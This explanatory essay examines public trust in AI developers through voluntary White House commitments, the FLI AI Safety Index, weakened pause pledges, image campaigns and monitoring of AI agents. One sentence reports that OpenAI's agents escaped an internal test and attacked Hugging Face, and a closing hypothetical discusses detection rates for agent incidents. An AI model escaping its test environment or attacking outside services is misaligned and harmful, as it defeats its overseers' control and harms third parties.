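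Trust researchers largely agree that distrust can be useful. Bachmann and colleagues note that distrusting someone who behaves in an untrustworthy way can be rational and functional, although they think society suffers when there is too little trust. They describe a study of the carmakers Honda and Nissan by Stevens, MacDuffie and Helper, who argue that trust between a company and its suppliers can be too high as well as too low. Nissan had grown complacent about its long-standing suppliers, so it offered them less generous terms and dropped those that refused. Similarly, customers who distrust an AI developer have a reason to ask for an audit, which may make the developer more careful.

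In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill points out that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, so some trust will always be misplaced.

### The cost of each mistake

People can trust a developer that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does. Both mistakes can harm the public.

| Who decides | Cost of trusting a careless or dishonest developer | Cost of distrusting a careful and honest one |
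|---|---|---|
| A patient with worrying symptoms | She follows bad advice, or strangers read her medical details | She misses advice that would have sent her to a doctor in time |
| An official | He lets the company police itself, and a dangerous model gets out | He spends his inspectors' time on the wrong company |
| A voter | She supports weak laws and bears the harm from an accident | She supports rules that delay useful products or drive out the most careful company |

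O'Neill's example of the second mistake is parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than the diseases. Distrusting every AI company equally also gives developers less reason to keep spending money on safety, because those that do gain no more public trust than those that do not.

How much to trust a company depends on what is at stake. Suppose trusting a company brings a gain G if it deserves trust and a loss L if it does not. Trusting it is worthwhile only if the chance that it deserves trust is greater than L ÷ (G + L).

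Asking a chatbot to improve a cover letter (G = 10, L = 5): 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 33%

Letting a company release a powerful model without outside tests (G = 10, L = 1,000): 1,000 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 99%

The numbers are invented, but they show why someone can use ChatGPT every day and still want inspectors at OpenAI without contradiction. Distrust also does less harm when a check is available. An official who doubts a careful company can test its model and then allow the release, so the public loses only some time and the price of the test.

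### Promises to the White House

The most direct test of a company's integrity is whether it keeps its promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments, which 15 of them made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits.

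The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had an insider threat programme. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Their average there was 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

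The average score means that outsiders could confirm about half of what the companies had promised. A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves.

High scores can also mislead. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they did not make any. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers left out leaks and press reports, so OpenAI could come first despite reports that it fell far short of its separate 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research.

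Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the White House commitments, which set no penalties and gave nobody the job of checking compliance. They recommend that future pledges be specific, suit each company's business, and require a public progress report, for example after six months.

The newest pledge has some of the same faults as earlier ones. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer, were among the companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms but sets no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge is too weak.

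### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than companies' promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

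The table sets the overall grades beside the White House scores. The highest possible score in the index is 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Governance and accountability | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 80% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 67% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | Did not sign |
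| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Did not sign |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score highest in both studies, but the index is much harsher. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for a first step towards keeping a vague promise, while the index's reviewers judged whether a company's precautions were good enough for the risks.

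The index's most serious finding about broken promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic, which once promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, now promises only to consider pausing, depending partly on what they do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors.

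The companies reasonably defend this change by arguing that the world may end up no safer if a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on. However, they already had competitors when they made the promises. Changing a policy openly is more honest than secretly breaking it, but it leaves anyone who relied on the original pledge just as exposed. In June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI supported having the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

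Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It said these companies' customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models allow independent scrutiny and prevent a handful of companies from deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair complaint about some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards. But Mistral had published no full safety framework, and openness would not have prevented it from doing so.

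There are other reasons for caution. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

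OpenAI's record that summer shows that such grades have value, but that a reader who looks only at the ranking can miss a more useful warning. The index put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company tested for a wide range of dangers. But it also criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after staff had been using a model widely, and recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. Later that month, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face.

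Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI develops, which is not unreasonable on this evidence. The leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, and outsiders can confirm only part of their other promises. But the companies differ greatly, and many people do not know this. Most Americans have no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, which the index ranks first. Better information might lead them to trust some developers more and others less.

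### Image campaigns

Companies that think the public underrates them can try persuasion. *AI companies 'need to do a much better job' talking about AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported in April that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. He blamed irresponsible talk for some of the hostility. The week before, a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home. In an NBC News poll, 46% of American voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively.

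OpenAI had turned to retro-style advertising by June, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026). Around the start of August, it took social media creators to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley, with beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*, described a backlash from people who thought the trip was tone-deaf given AI's environmental and economic harms. OpenAI said the creators were there to try its new work tools and that such events were standard in the technology industry.

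People with interests in AI also pay for political messages. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums (Fortune, 2025). The Tech Oversight Project's *Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad Campaign* (2026) accused the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, of promoting the industry's views through influencers who did not disclose that their posts were adverts. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and was responding to a *WIRED* investigation.

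OpenAI states that it has given no money to super PACs, and that Brockman and his wife support Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* questions how separate OpenAI and Leading the Future are, noting that Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill shortly after OpenAI did. The timing does not prove that they coordinated. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders have also given Leading the Future $25 million each, so it has other donors' interests to consider.

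There is a good case for persuasion if people underrate real benefits or safeguards. Probably few people know that OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release or that, according to its chair, it has requested delays. Even a company that has earned some trust is unlikely to get it from people who don't know what it did. The White House study found that none of the 16 companies had shown that it was supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI's abilities and limits, although all had promised to. Companies that did more of this would be keeping their promise as well as improving their reputations.

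Lehane may also be right that some fears are exaggerated. Angelo cites a February study in which most of 6,000 executives had seen little effect from AI on their companies' operations. However, the same finding weakens the claim that AI is already helping ordinary families a lot.

Some of the frightening predictions came from people who run AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. If he believes this, keeping quiet might improve the public's opinion of AI companies, but it would be less honest.

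The main argument against image campaigns is that they work equally well for dishonest developers, who can buy the same adverts as honest ones. Running them is therefore not evidence that a company deserves trust. An advert about beekeeping or a father's school project also does not address doubts about whether executives mislead their directors. Undisclosed advertising is worse, because viewers cannot allow for the advertiser's interest, and if they find out, they have a new reason to distrust the industry.

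Reputation experts naturally see more value in corporate communication. Paul Argenti of Dartmouth College told Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) that the first company to understand it "is going to win". He may be right about sales, but whether the public also benefits depends on whether the campaign contains claims that people can check.

### When trust and trustworthiness move apart

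Suppose a developer sets up a safety council of famous scientists and advertises it nationally, but gives it no staff, no access to test results and no power to delay a release. Trust in the company might rise from 30% to 40%, because people assume that such scientists would not tolerate carelessness, but releases would go ahead as before. The public would be worse off if officials dropped a plan for real inspections because of the extra trust.

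A second developer makes no announcement but improves its monitoring of AI agents during internal tests and publishes every incident it finds. Its old monitoring caught 5% of incidents, and the new system catches 60%. Engineers use what they learn to halve the number of incidents.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 40 | 20 |
| Share that the company detects | 5% | 60% |
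| Incidents the public hears about | 2 | 12 |

The company has become twice as safe by this measure, but the public hears about six times as many incidents and may well trust it less.

O'Neill saw a similar pattern in public services. In her 2009 lecture, she argued that decades of stricter accountability had coincided with falling trust, partly because the new systems did not give ordinary people evidence they could understand. Her example was the long consent forms doctors must give patients. A short, honest explanation would often win more trust but would not meet the rules. In her TEDx talk, however, she doubted that polls showed much of a decline in trust, so the pattern may be weaker than she first thought.

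The second developer could make its figures easier to interpret by testing its own monitoring. If outside evaluators secretly staged 50 harmless incidents and the company caught 30, it could publish that 60% detection rate beside the 12 real incidents it detected. Readers could then work out that about 20 had probably happened. If the company had also published its earlier detection rate, readers could see that the estimated total had fallen from about 40.
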